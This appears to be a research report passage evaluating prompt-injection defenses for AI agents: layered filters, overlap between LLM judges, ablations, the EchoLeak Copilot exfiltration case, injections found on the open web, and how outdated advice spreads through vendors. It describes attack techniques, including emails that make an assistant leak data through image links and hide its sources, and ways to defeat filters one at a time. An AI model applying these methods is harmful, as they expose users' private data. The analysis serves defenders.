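Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. One arranges meetings by email and has access to the user's private calendar, so it closely resembles the email assistant. Its reading model turns the other person's messages into a list of proposed time slots. In 100 simulated email exchanges, an injection made an ordinary agent leak calendar details 63% of the time, while the protected agent never leaked any. Without an attack, the ordinary agent arranged 90% of the meetings and the protected one 91%.

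The second agent shops online, and its reading model reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10. The attack success rate fell from 31.7% to zero without any loss of usefulness. The third agent fixes software bugs, and protection reduced its success rate at this task from 68.3% to 45.0%. Its planning model receives only categories and line numbers, which leave out some details of the bug report.

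These tests used a fixed set of attacks, but the protection comes from restricting the data types, not from recognizing attacks. Choosing those types takes work, and the researchers needed considerable testing to settle on a set for the bug-fixing agent.

False content can still get through. For example, a fake review can receive a high score, and a stranger can propose meeting times they don't intend to keep. The meeting agent also copies a text description into the calendar without showing it to the planning model. An injection in that description could stay in the calendar until an unprotected assistant reads it.

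### What the guides say about limits

All the guides compared earlier recommend least privilege, but only David C's post and OWASP's 2026 list prioritize limiting what the system can do. Most of the guides include too little detail about how to apply such limits. The most practical example is Android Developers' tool for looking up a single contact. A developer could similarly build a search tool that returns only one supplier's mail.

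The rule about dropping privileges specifies which tools an assistant shouldn't have while it reads strangers' mail, but not how the assistant can then send the reply that the manager wants. David C refers readers to the papers on CaMeL and the design patterns for that, without describing either. The post also doesn't mention how much these designs can reduce an assistant's usefulness, though the independent measurements came out only in the following months.

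The guides give more help with when to ask for human approval than with what to show the person approving. For the email assistant, a useful confirmation would show the recipient and the full text, reveal any invisible characters, and mark which parts came from the supplier's message.

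## Does stacking several weak defenses make a strong one?

Most guides say that each measure they recommend can fail, so they recommend several at once. Rubinlake's *Prompt Injection Defenses*, published by a consultancy, warns that no single filter is enough and recommends "defense in depth", which means protecting a system with several layers. Stacking defenses stops more fixed attacks, but against an attacker who adapts, its value depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks and whether the attacker can beat them one at a time.

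### The case for layers

An imperfect layer can still be useful. If an email assistant has a detector, a carefully worded prompt and a check on its answers, an attacker needs text that gets past all three. Finding it usually takes more tries than beating a single defense, and someone who has copied a known attack from the internet will probably give up.

Layers can also check different parts of the system. A filter on the user's messages will miss an injection in a retrieved document, but a check on the model's answer may detect its effect.

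Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the automated attacker needed about 2,770 attempts to get past the most durable prompt wording. A company that recognized the failures and suspended the account after 50 of them would have stopped the attack early. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) proposes two alarms. One goes off when a single conversation triggers too many blocks, the other when an unusual share of all conversations does, which suggests an automated campaign.

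There is also a practical argument for stacking defenses. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". If no complete fix exists, a company that still wants the product can only use partial measures, and using several seems better than using one.

### The arithmetic of independence

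Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the extra filters add only cost and false alarms.

Most real filters fall somewhere in between. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that both miss as

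p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% together miss 1% if φ is 0, 5.5% if φ is 0.5, and 10% if φ is 1.

Stacking filters also increases false alarms, because any one filter can reject a harmless message. If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, together they flag about 3%. In the earlier example of a million emails, false alarms would rise from 9,999 to about 29,700.

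### Measured overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much such failures overlap. The checks in this study examine what an agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, rather than the text it has read. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

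| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two models missed almost five times as many actions together as they would have if their misses were independent, while the number missed by both the rules and the model was very close to what independence would predict. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. A DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with the Claude models as they shared with one another.

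Yang also converts these results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of attacks that the whole stack misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two Claude models, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Across all the combinations of two judges, n ranged from 1.2 to 1.6. For the rules with one judge, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.1.

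Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, counting escalations to a human as misses. But the new rules caught no dangerous action that had previously got past a stack of three judges. A vendor could truthfully advertise the update's better detection rate, but a customer with the other layers in place would gain nothing from it.

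These results come from a fixed set of actions with no adaptive attacker. The near-independence of the rules is also less useful than it looks, because they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid them all.

### Attacks on the whole stack

An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that every layer misses, rather than picking attacks at random. The search is much easier if the attacker can work on each layer separately. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, it takes at most 30 tries to open.

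Filters can have the same weakness. If three independent filters each miss 10% of texts, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 1,000 random tries on average. An attacker who can find a way past each filter separately and then combine the three needs about 30. Combining them may not work, since wording that gets past one filter can trigger another. Still, it makes sense not to tell users which filter rejected their text. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a series of safeguards by breaking them one after another.

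In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three attempts to build a strong image-recognition defense out of weak ones. Two of the three used parts designed to work together. An adaptive attacker beat all three with only small changes to the images.

Nasr and colleagues report the same for language models, writing that their attacks got past the detectors "even when multiple guardrails are combined". But they give no success rate for any combination, and they chose to evaluate each of the 12 defenses in isolation. Their study is strong evidence against single defenses but provides little evidence about how much stacking them adds.

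Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the effect of stacking defenses, although against jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, and ran an automated attacker against each safeguard separately and then against combinations. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. With six of the safeguards together it succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Only 47% of requests had got past every safeguard in the separate tests, which suggested that the stack would do better than it did. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

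The seventh safeguard was a separate model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. It reduced the attack success rate to 3% by itself, and adding the other six lowered that only to 2%. A stack can therefore look strong because of a single layer. The 3% figure also overstates that layer's security, since a different attack method with a much smaller search budget got past it 19% of the time.

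With all the safeguards active, the system rejected or refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 when none were active. For 23 of the 83, no safeguard caused a refusal on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or its context, and the combined changes evidently made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence for stacking under adaptive attack. It tested a combination of input filtering, delimiters and several kinds of protective wording, each of which had eventually failed when used alone. Against the combination, only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything, and the worst leak scored too low to have contained a secret. The layers clearly made the attacker's job harder, but this was one campaign against one model. A longer campaign might have succeeded, since the earlier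 breakthroughs had come suddenly after long quiet periods.

When the researchers added the check on the model's answers, the scoring program found no leaks. But the check and the program both search for exact text, so they would have missed a secret that the model had encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

### The ablation by Ahmed and colleagues

The most detailed results for layered protection against prompt injection come from the June 2026 paper by Ahmed and colleagues. They built a customer-support chatbot that retrieves passages from 500 documents, and ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its protection has three layers:

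- Layer 1 checks the user's message with a list of attack patterns and a trained classifier.
- Layer 2 labels each part of the prompt by its source, tells the model which sources have priority, and scans retrieved documents for known attack patterns.
- Layer 3 checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's normal role.

They then ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The table gives averages for the three models. The third column is calculated from the single-layer results, assuming each layer stops the same share of attacks whichever other layers are present.

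| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if independent | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% |
| 1 | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| 2 | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| 3 | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

All three layers together did better than would be expected if their effects were independent. That is plausible because they examine different things. Layer 1 has no access to documents, for example, so layer 2 can catch attacks that layer 1 can't. But the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The single layers lowered the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while the full stack lowered it by 60.1.

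Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed test set of 284 attacks and left testing against an attacker who knows the defenses to future work. They also paraphrased each original attack twice before dividing the collection into training and test sets. If versions of the same attack ended up in both, the test was easier for the classifier than real use would be. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, 12 used wording that layer 1 didn't recognize and 8 were mild suggestions in documents. An attacker who adapts to the defenses would write more attacks of these kinds.

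Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The sources the paper describes add up to 2,240 attacks, but its dataset table lists 2,840. The full stack blocks fewer harmless queries than layer 1 alone, even though adding layers can't undo a block by layer 1. The paper attributes this to layer 2 leaving fewer injections for layer 3, but harmless queries contain no injections. The results support using layers that monitor different places, but the 11.3% figure is too uncertain to use for planning.

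### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could get past several layers of defense in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email from outside the organization could make Copilot leak this data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025.

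*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The email's instructions made Copilot place sensitive information in the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

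Four protections were in place, and the attack got past all of them.

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep injections away from the model | The email read like instructions for a human recipient |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from answers | It didn't recognize every way of writing a link |
| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from contacting other sites | An approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites |
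| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email asked its reader never to mention it |

These protections had little in common and failed for unrelated reasons, but the researchers still got past them one at a time. An early version of the attack required the employee to click a link, a later one required them to accept an invitation to a website, and the final version required neither.

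Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said that no customers had been affected. Writing on 11 June, after the fix was out, Willison (2025) blamed the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Ravia similarly argues that an outside email should never have been able to direct the model to internal data. Aim sells filters against such attacks, and Ravia recommends them, but this diagnosis supports restricting what the model can access while it reads an outside email.

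Restrictions can have gaps too. The link removal and the list of approved sources were fixed rules that no wording could change, but they allowed too much.

### How skilled are present attackers?

The people behind EchoLeak were professional researchers with time to study one product. Most attackers on the open web seem much less capable. For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They looked for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the suspicious text, and checked the results by hand.

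Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as instructions telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary or recommend their business over others. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files from the user's computer. Google thinks the deletion command it gives as an example is unlikely to work, and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. It found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

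Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't say how many there were, so the increase could be from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week.

Google's method probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are. A search for well-known phrases finds crude attacks most easily, and would likely miss a text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and all private email. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to automate their work.

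For now, a simple filter would probably stop many of the injections that a web-browsing assistant encounters. A company with data worth stealing also has to expect more capable attackers, and web data is little help in estimating how many there are.

### Joining a filter to a limit

Adding a second detector to an email assistant gives the attacker another classifier to evade, but the same harmless-looking text may fool both. A fixed limit on whom the assistant can email applies however the attacker words the hidden instruction.

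Such a limit doesn't keep false information out of a permitted reply, but a detector would catch some of the cruder attempts to insert it. The two measures complement each other because they stop different attacks, whereas two detectors mostly stop the same ones.

Fixed rules count as a limit only if they are strict enough. Yang's rules list dangerous patterns and allow most other actions, which helps explain why they missed so much in an unfamiliar area. A rule that allows only listed actions would block unfamiliar ones by default, including some that the user needs. Yang did not test this kind of rule.

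Rubinlake now sensibly tells clients to start by restricting each agent's tools and permissions, and calls prompt-level filtering "the weakest layer". A developer who has done that can add a filter with few false alarms to stop crude attacks, and logging to reveal persistent ones. Further filters should be added only if they improve the assembled system's results in tests with both harmless inputs and adaptive attacks, because neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict a stack's performance from the scores of its parts.

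## How does weak or outdated advice reach organizations that deploy models?

Developers may get advice on prompt injection from the manual of the platform their company uses, a consultant or a code review tool, without ever opening OWASP's list or a research paper. This advice is often secondhand, and sometimes the original date, the warnings or the conditions under which it works are missing.

Comparing texts and dates can show the route a piece of advice took, but not how many organizations followed it or what other protections they had.

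### Salesforce and the sandwich defense

Salesforce, a business software company, runs AgentExchange, a marketplace where other companies offer add-ons for its AI agents. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* requires every add-on that contains prompts to guard against prompt injection. Developers who put untrusted text in a prompt must use a defense, but Salesforce lets them choose which and notes that they may need to combine several.

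Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, online in August 2026, describes two such strategies. The first is to surround untrusted text with a long random sequence generated for each request. Salesforce rejects fixed symbols such as quotation marks, which is consistent with Hines and colleagues' findings on delimiters. The second is sandwiching, which Salesforce recommends without warning of any weaknesses. For an example, it refers readers to an article by Learn Prompting, a company that teaches prompt writing. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Mitigation Resources*, online in July 2026, lists the same article.

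That article, *Sandwich Defense* by Sander Schulhoff, takes about a minute to read. Schulhoff last updated it on 23 October 2024. It shows a translation prompt with a reminder of the task added after the user's text, and gives no test results. It warns that the defense is vulnerable to a "defined dictionary attack", in which the attacker supplies a false meaning for the closing reminder. An old copy of Learn Prompting's overview, *Defensive Measures*, says more broadly that there are "few to no defenses" against prompt injection. Salesforce's page about sandwiching includes neither warning.

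A year after updating the article, Schulhoff was one of the main contributors to the study by Nasr and colleagues, whose search attack beat sandwiching more than 95% of the time. USENIX's author list for the study gives Schulhoff's affiliation as Learn Prompting. The study cites Schulhoff's article as its source for the defense. In November 2026 the article was still online and didn't mention the study, so a developer who came to it from Salesforce would not have learned about the study there.

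In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff calls defenses that rely on extra instructions in the prompt "truly the worst of the worst" and says a contest in early 2023 had already shown that they did not work at all. This overstates the evidence, since sandwiching stops many fixed attacks on some models. But if Schulhoff held this view in 2024, the updated article barely reflected it.

Other writers kept recommending sandwiching after the study came out. Wild Pines' *The Sandwich Defense*, a blog post from 31 January 2026, presents it as a way to structure prompts "so attackers can't hijack your AI agent". Its reasoning is that models give more weight to the end of a text, where an injection often sits, but this doesn't cover injections written to look like a step in the task.

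Salesforce's advice has a large potential audience. According to Tekunda, a company that builds Salesforce add-ons, AgentExchange opened in 2025 with more than 200 partners, and Salesforce said that everything they published had passed a security review. Partners can choose a strategy other than sandwiching, so not all of them necessarily used it. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Solution* also sets separate requirements for the actions an agent can take, so a partner's prompts should not be the only protection. Salesforce tells partners that the guidance is evolving and that they should look out for new strategies. A partner who followed this advice could find the study, but Salesforce's list of resources would not lead them to it.

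### OWASP's template as a pass-or-fail check

AI coding agents can load "skills", which are files of written instructions for a particular job. *Prompt Injection Security Review*, a skill on skills.sh that was online in April 2026, tells an agent how to review a company's code for prompt injection risks. Of its 51 checks, 23 come from OWASP's 2025 entry and cheat sheet. The rest come from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of countermeasures, and from NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

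One check turns the sample prompt in OWASP's cheat sheet into a requirement. Wherever the code builds a prompt, the agent looks for three elements:

- system instructions, either in a labelled block or in the system message
- a labelled block that contains all text from users and outside sources
- a reminder right after this block that everything in it is data, not instructions

If one of them is missing, the code fails, and the skill rates the failure "CRITICAL", which it defines as a weakness that an attacker can exploit now, with no mitigation present. The skill rates a failure to apply least privilege only "HIGH", its second-highest rating.

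The check can fail a better design than the one it requires. Suppose the recruiting assistant receives the recruiter's request as an ordinary message and the CV inside tags with a random marker. The code fails because the recruiter's request is also user input, and the skill requires user input to be in the data block, above a reminder not to follow it. A simple program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, with no tools or private data, would also fail at the "CRITICAL" level without the labels.

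The skill's template, labeled the "canonical OWASP structured prompt pattern", also differs from OWASP's. It adds a line of three hyphens before and after the untrusted text, while OWASP's has no such lines. The skill's Python example doesn't remove these hyphens from the untrusted text, so an attacker can type them to close the block early. Salesforce tells developers to avoid this kind of fixed delimiter.

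### How StruQ became a reference for a plain template

When code fails the check, the skill has the agent recommend the template and cite OWASP's cheat sheet, followed by "StruQ, 2024" in brackets. A manager reading the report would reasonably assume that researchers had tested the template.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tests a defense that relies on reserved tokens, a filtering front end and special training, and the template includes none of these. A company that rents a finished commercial model can't repeat the training, because the training starts from a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

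The template's claimed connection to StruQ grew stronger as the advice passed from OWASP to the skill. Next to its template, OWASP refers readers to StruQ for "the foundational approach to structured queries", but it doesn't claim that the template works as well as StruQ. The skill cites StruQ in support of the template itself.

The StruQ paper even contains evidence against OWASP's template, which has one heading above the instruction, another above the input, and a warning. Chen and colleagues' example of an ordinary, vulnerable query has headings in the same places. They also conclude that adding text that asks the model to beware of injections "is not secure against the best attacks".

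Chen and colleagues also describe an attack in which the untrusted text contains a fake answer to the first task, followed by a new instruction under a copy of the application's heading. They consider the attack most effective when it copies the headings exactly. StruQ's front end removes the delimiters that such a copy needs. OWASP's sample code doesn't remove its own headings from the user's text, and an attacker can look them up because the cheat sheet is public.

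StruQ itself has limits that a short citation leaves out. Chen and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of every hand-written attack they tested to below 2%, but the tree-of-attacks method that IBM mentions still succeeded 9% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. They call StruQ "not yet fully secure".

The skill also omits OWASP's main caveat. The cheat sheet's checklist tells developers to "Understand limitations of current defenses against persistent attacks", but none of the skill's 51 checks corresponds to this item, perhaps because an agent can't check a developer's understanding by searching code. Two checks address repeated attempts, one by limiting the number of requests and the other by raising alerts, but the skill rates both only "MEDIUM".

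Many of the skill's other checks are sound. It has the agent trace untrusted text from emails, files and databases, and it gives a "CRITICAL" rating to code that lets a model delete data or send email without a person's approval. Its MITRE section also requires filters in actual code, "Not just prompt engineering". A company that fixed every problem the skill found would have real limits on its system, but one short of time might paste in the template first, because that is probably the quickest way to clear a "CRITICAL" failure.

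### The AWS guide and its copies

The web version of the guide by Cui and colleagues is dated March 2024 under its title. A PDF edition opens with a 2025 copyright notice, so a reader could easily think the advice is a year newer than it is.

The same three AWS employees later turned the guide into a blog post. The University of Hong Kong's school for continuing education has republished it as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure RAG applications using prompt engineering on Amazon Bedrock*. That copy was online in May 2026 without a date. The main clue to its age is in the test results, where the model answers questions with company earnings from 2023. The copy keeps the warnings that other models need a modified template and that telling a model to obey a wrapper is not enough.

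The blog post also contains the full test behind the advice. Cui and colleagues typed 17 questions into each version of their financial assistant. The plain template scored −3 and the protected one scored 17, the maximum, which means they counted all 17 of its responses as successes.

The model answered 16 of the 17 test messages with the fixed reply "Prompt Attack Detected". A template that gave this reply to everything would probably have scored about as well, because the test contained no ordinary questions about company finances. In one of the messages, a user says they miss an earlier conversation and asks whether they did something wrong. The message asks for nothing harmful, but the test counts it as an attempt to exploit friendliness, and the template gained a point for reporting it as an attack.

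The blog post also recommends AWS's Guardrails filter, and does so before any of the measures from the original guide. The guide's corresponding page, AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks*, doesn't mention Guardrails. The blog post's first takeaway "from this experiment" is that combining Guardrails with the prompt wording makes an application even more robust. That may be true, but the experiment compared only the two templates.

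HKU SPACE AI Hub, the Hong Kong site, has also republished newer AWS advice, *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which tells developers to tag retrieved documents as user input so that the filter checks them for hidden instructions. The older post's template puts retrieved documents inside the trusted section. The site's copy of the older post has no date, so a student who finds both can't easily tell which one reflects AWS's later thinking.

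AWS's developer tools also lead back to the 2024 guide. In September 2026, the documentation for Strands Agents, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents, still linked to the guide's list of common attacks. Just above the link, a sample prompt tells the model to check its input for SQL, script tags and command sequences before carrying out the user's request. This relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. A polite instruction hidden in a CV contains none of these, so the model would have to catch it under the prompt's last item, "potentially malicious content".

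Barking Iguana's post, part of a series for people studying for an AWS exam in generative AI development, is a better example. It does not copy the 2024 template, and it covers changes that AWS made to its agent service in July 2026. For a support assistant that can issue refunds, the post explains that a refund limit in the prompt is only advice to the model, and that the developer should enforce the limit in the billing system and have a person approve refunds.

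Even so, the post's table comparing the controls omits a caveat from the text. According to the text, delimiters are not a hard boundary, and an attacker can try to close the tag. The table just has a tick for delimiters under "Stops indirect injection". Someone revising for an exam is more likely to memorize the table.

Good advice can also spread through AWS guidance. Classmethod's *Prompt Injection Countermeasures for Custom Chat Agents in Amazon Quick* (July 2026) cites AWS's documentation and recommends choosing explicitly which data and actions a chat agent may use, because if the developer chooses none, the agent may use everything that the person chatting with it can access. Many of the better-known guides lack such practical instructions for applying least privilege.

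### What consultancies pass on

Tech Mahindra, a large IT services company, published *AWS Mechanism for Safeguarding Generative AI Workloads* without a date. One of its two authors is a security specialist at AWS, and parts of the text closely follow AWS's Bedrock manual. AWS recommends penetration testing, static code analysis and dynamic application security testing, then tells customers to update their "Amazon Bedrock SDK, libraries, and dependencies". Tech Mahindra recommends the same three kinds of test in the same order, and the same updates in nearly the same words. It also repeats AWS's advice to use parameterized queries and avoid joining strings.

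The confusion between prompt injection and SQL injection gets worse when the advice is repeated. The AWS manual compares the two attacks, whereas Tech Mahindra's example of what input validation should stop is an attacker who injects SQL code to reach the stored chat history. The recommended measures are to remove special characters, limit the length of the input, and block known malicious strings. These suit SQL injection, but none of them would reliably stop an ordinary English sentence that asks the model to do something else.

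In the second of the article's five steps, content moderation, Tech Mahindra recommends Bedrock's separate filter for prompt attacks but doesn't mention the special tags that the filter needs with some ways of calling a model.

Tech Mahindra's article gives the example of a shop's chatbot that can place orders "without human intervention". The article's five steps include requiring users to log in and giving each part of the system only the permissions it needs, both of which would limit the damage. But they don't include having a person confirm an order, although the article elsewhere cites OWASP's list, which recommends human approval for risky actions.

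Smaller consultancies also mix strong and weak measures. Kobrin (2026) wrote *AI Guardrails and Advice* for Neurons Lab, an AWS partner that reports having more than 100 clients. Kobrin counts Bedrock Guardrails among the best safeguards in the industry. Kobrin's evidence is that it can block most harmful content and filter out at least 75% of a model's made-up answers in applications that search documents, but neither claim is about prompt injection.

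Kobrin also recommends limiting input length because many attacks are long. This wouldn't help the recruiting assistant, since any limit that allows a whole CV will also allow one hidden line. Other items on Kobrin's list are more useful, such as giving the model only the access it needs and blocking users who repeatedly try and fail to attack it.

Some old advice is still sound. In a one-page overview from 2024, the security consultancy WithSecure called language models "inherently susceptible to injection" because they don't separate instructions from data. It recommended filters and spotlighting, but also least privilege, narrow limits on what each tool accepts, and checks in the systems that receive the model's output. A client who followed all of this advice in 2024 would have had little to change when OWASP shifted its emphasis to limits in 2026.

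### Superseded editions of OWASP's list

Several security companies still explain outdated editions of OWASP's list. On 10 September 2026, a page by CrowdStrike, a large security company, explained version 1.1 alongside banners for the company's 2026 reports. OWASP had replaced that version with the 2025 list in November 2024, almost 22 months earlier. It had also published another edition in August 2026, but that one was only five weeks old, so its absence is understandable. *What Is LLM (Large Language Model) Security?* by CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks, online in August 2026, used the newer 2025 list.

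The edition matters little for prompt injection, which has always ranked first, but it matters more for neighbouring risks. The table combines CrowdStrike's page with the changes Respan reports.

| Risk | Version 1.1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Using the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

"Excessive agency" means giving a model too much power to act on its own. The amount of power a model has largely determines how much damage an injection can do. A company that worked through version 1.1 in order would reach this risk near the end.

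CrowdStrike uses OWASP's names for the risks so that teams can match them to their internal controls and risk registers, where companies track their risks. The outdated numbers are therefore a practical problem. LLM07 means insecure plugins in version 1.1, but in the 2025 list, according to a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, it means system prompt leakage. Two departments could both report that they had dealt with LLM07 and mean different risks.

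CrowdStrike's page gives sound advice, although its headings come from an outdated edition. It recommends requiring approval outside the model's control for high-impact actions and never acting on the model's language alone.

A printable edition can stay in use even longer, because the publisher can't update copies that people have already printed. In January 2026, Snyk's *Addressing risks in the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* offered readers a cheat sheet to download and pin up. The PDF still lists "Model theft" in tenth place, although OWASP's 2025 list made it part of a broader entry.

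A summary can change the meaning of OWASP's guidance even when it uses the right edition. *Defending the prompt*, part of a series that the trade publication SC Media produced with OWASP, calls the system prompt the "first and most effective control point". OWASP's 2025 entry lists the role statement first, but it doesn't rank its seven measures by effectiveness. The article does keep OWASP's warning that nobody can eliminate prompt injection, though.

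In another case, a general requirement turned into the wrong instruction. *[ISM] LLM risk mitigation (OWASP top 10)*, a page from someone's personal library of security controls, begins with a requirement to mitigate the risks on OWASP's list. "ISM" probably refers to the Australian government's Information Security Manual. The page's version of the requirement doesn't name an edition of the list. The library's guidance on meeting the requirement recommends parameterized queries to protect the model's inputs from injection, but language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries.

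### What vendors gain

Many of the companies that publish advice also sell a product that fits it. Schulhoff describes how such a sale might go, and acknowledges that the account is partly speculative. A security vendor runs an automated attack tool on a client's model and finds successful attacks, as it would with any current model. The worried client then buys the vendor's filter. According to Schulhoff, the same tool would also defeat the filter, but the client doesn't see that test.

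The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support the last step of this account, but not the claim that vendors usually sell this way. Schulhoff also has something to sell, as the post ends by advertising courses in attacking AI systems and private tests for companies.

Schulhoff also wrongly argued in the post that CaMeL, the design that fixes an agent's program before the agent reads outside text, fails when an agent has to both read and send email. According to a note dated 10 February 2026, this misrepresents the original design, and the attack described doesn't work against it. The incorrect passage remains below the note, but readers see the correction first.

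Some vendors claim to cover all of OWASP's advice. SafePrompt says its product covers all of OWASP's primary measures against prompt injection and takes less than 20 minutes to set up. Least privilege and human approval depend on how the customer's own system works, so an outside product probably could not provide them in that time. SafePrompt also presents an "official definition" that differs from the opening of OWASP's entry. It mentions only malicious users, so it leaves out indirect injections such as the line hidden in a CV.

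Companies that criticize guardrails can also be promoting their own products. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, a June 2025 interview, the head of the security company Mindgard discusses its research on getting past filters. The article notes that many filters are AI classifiers with some of the same weaknesses as the models they protect. Blue41's *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* gives a convincing example, in which a harmless-looking comment in an email makes an assistant apply the wrong processing rule. Blue41 then introduces its own product, which looks for unusual behaviour by agents.

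Independent tests have found the same weakness in filters, so these interests don't make the criticism wrong. But the interests may help explain which measures get the most attention. A company can sell nearly the same filter to thousands of customers, while removing an unnecessary tool from an agent takes a developer who knows that agent and often requires no purchase. Vendors don't always put their products first, though. AWS earns money from Guardrails, but its documentation also contains the advice about limiting data and actions that Classmethod passed on.

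### How many organizations follow the advice?

No published survey or study of code seems to have counted how many organizations use sandwiching, OWASP's template or the AWS template. Readers downloaded OWASP's newest list 10,000 times in 48 hours, which shows interest in the list but not what they did with it. The 200 partners on AgentExchange and the 100 clients of Neurons Lab had a reason to read certain advice, but nobody has reported which defenses they chose.

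Similar wording doesn't always prove copying either. Sandwiching is simple enough that two people could easily think of it separately, so a blog post that recommends it may not have got the idea from Learn Prompting. But the match between Tech Mahindra's article and the AWS manual is too close to be a coincidence, and the skill names OWASP as its source.

Researchers could measure part of this with fairly little effort. The second part of OWASP's template has an unusual heading, USER_DATA_TO_PROCESS, which they could search for in public code. They would have to exclude tutorials and abandoned projects, and they would miss the private code where most companies probably keep their prompts. Salesforce is in a better position because it reviews the add-ons on AgentExchange and could publish how many rely on each strategy.

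A survey of companies could cover private systems, but its questions would have to be specific. A company that has switched on Bedrock's filter would truthfully say it uses an injection detector, even if the filter checks nothing because tags are missing. Asking which text the filter receives and what the model can do without human approval would reveal much more about how well the company is protected.
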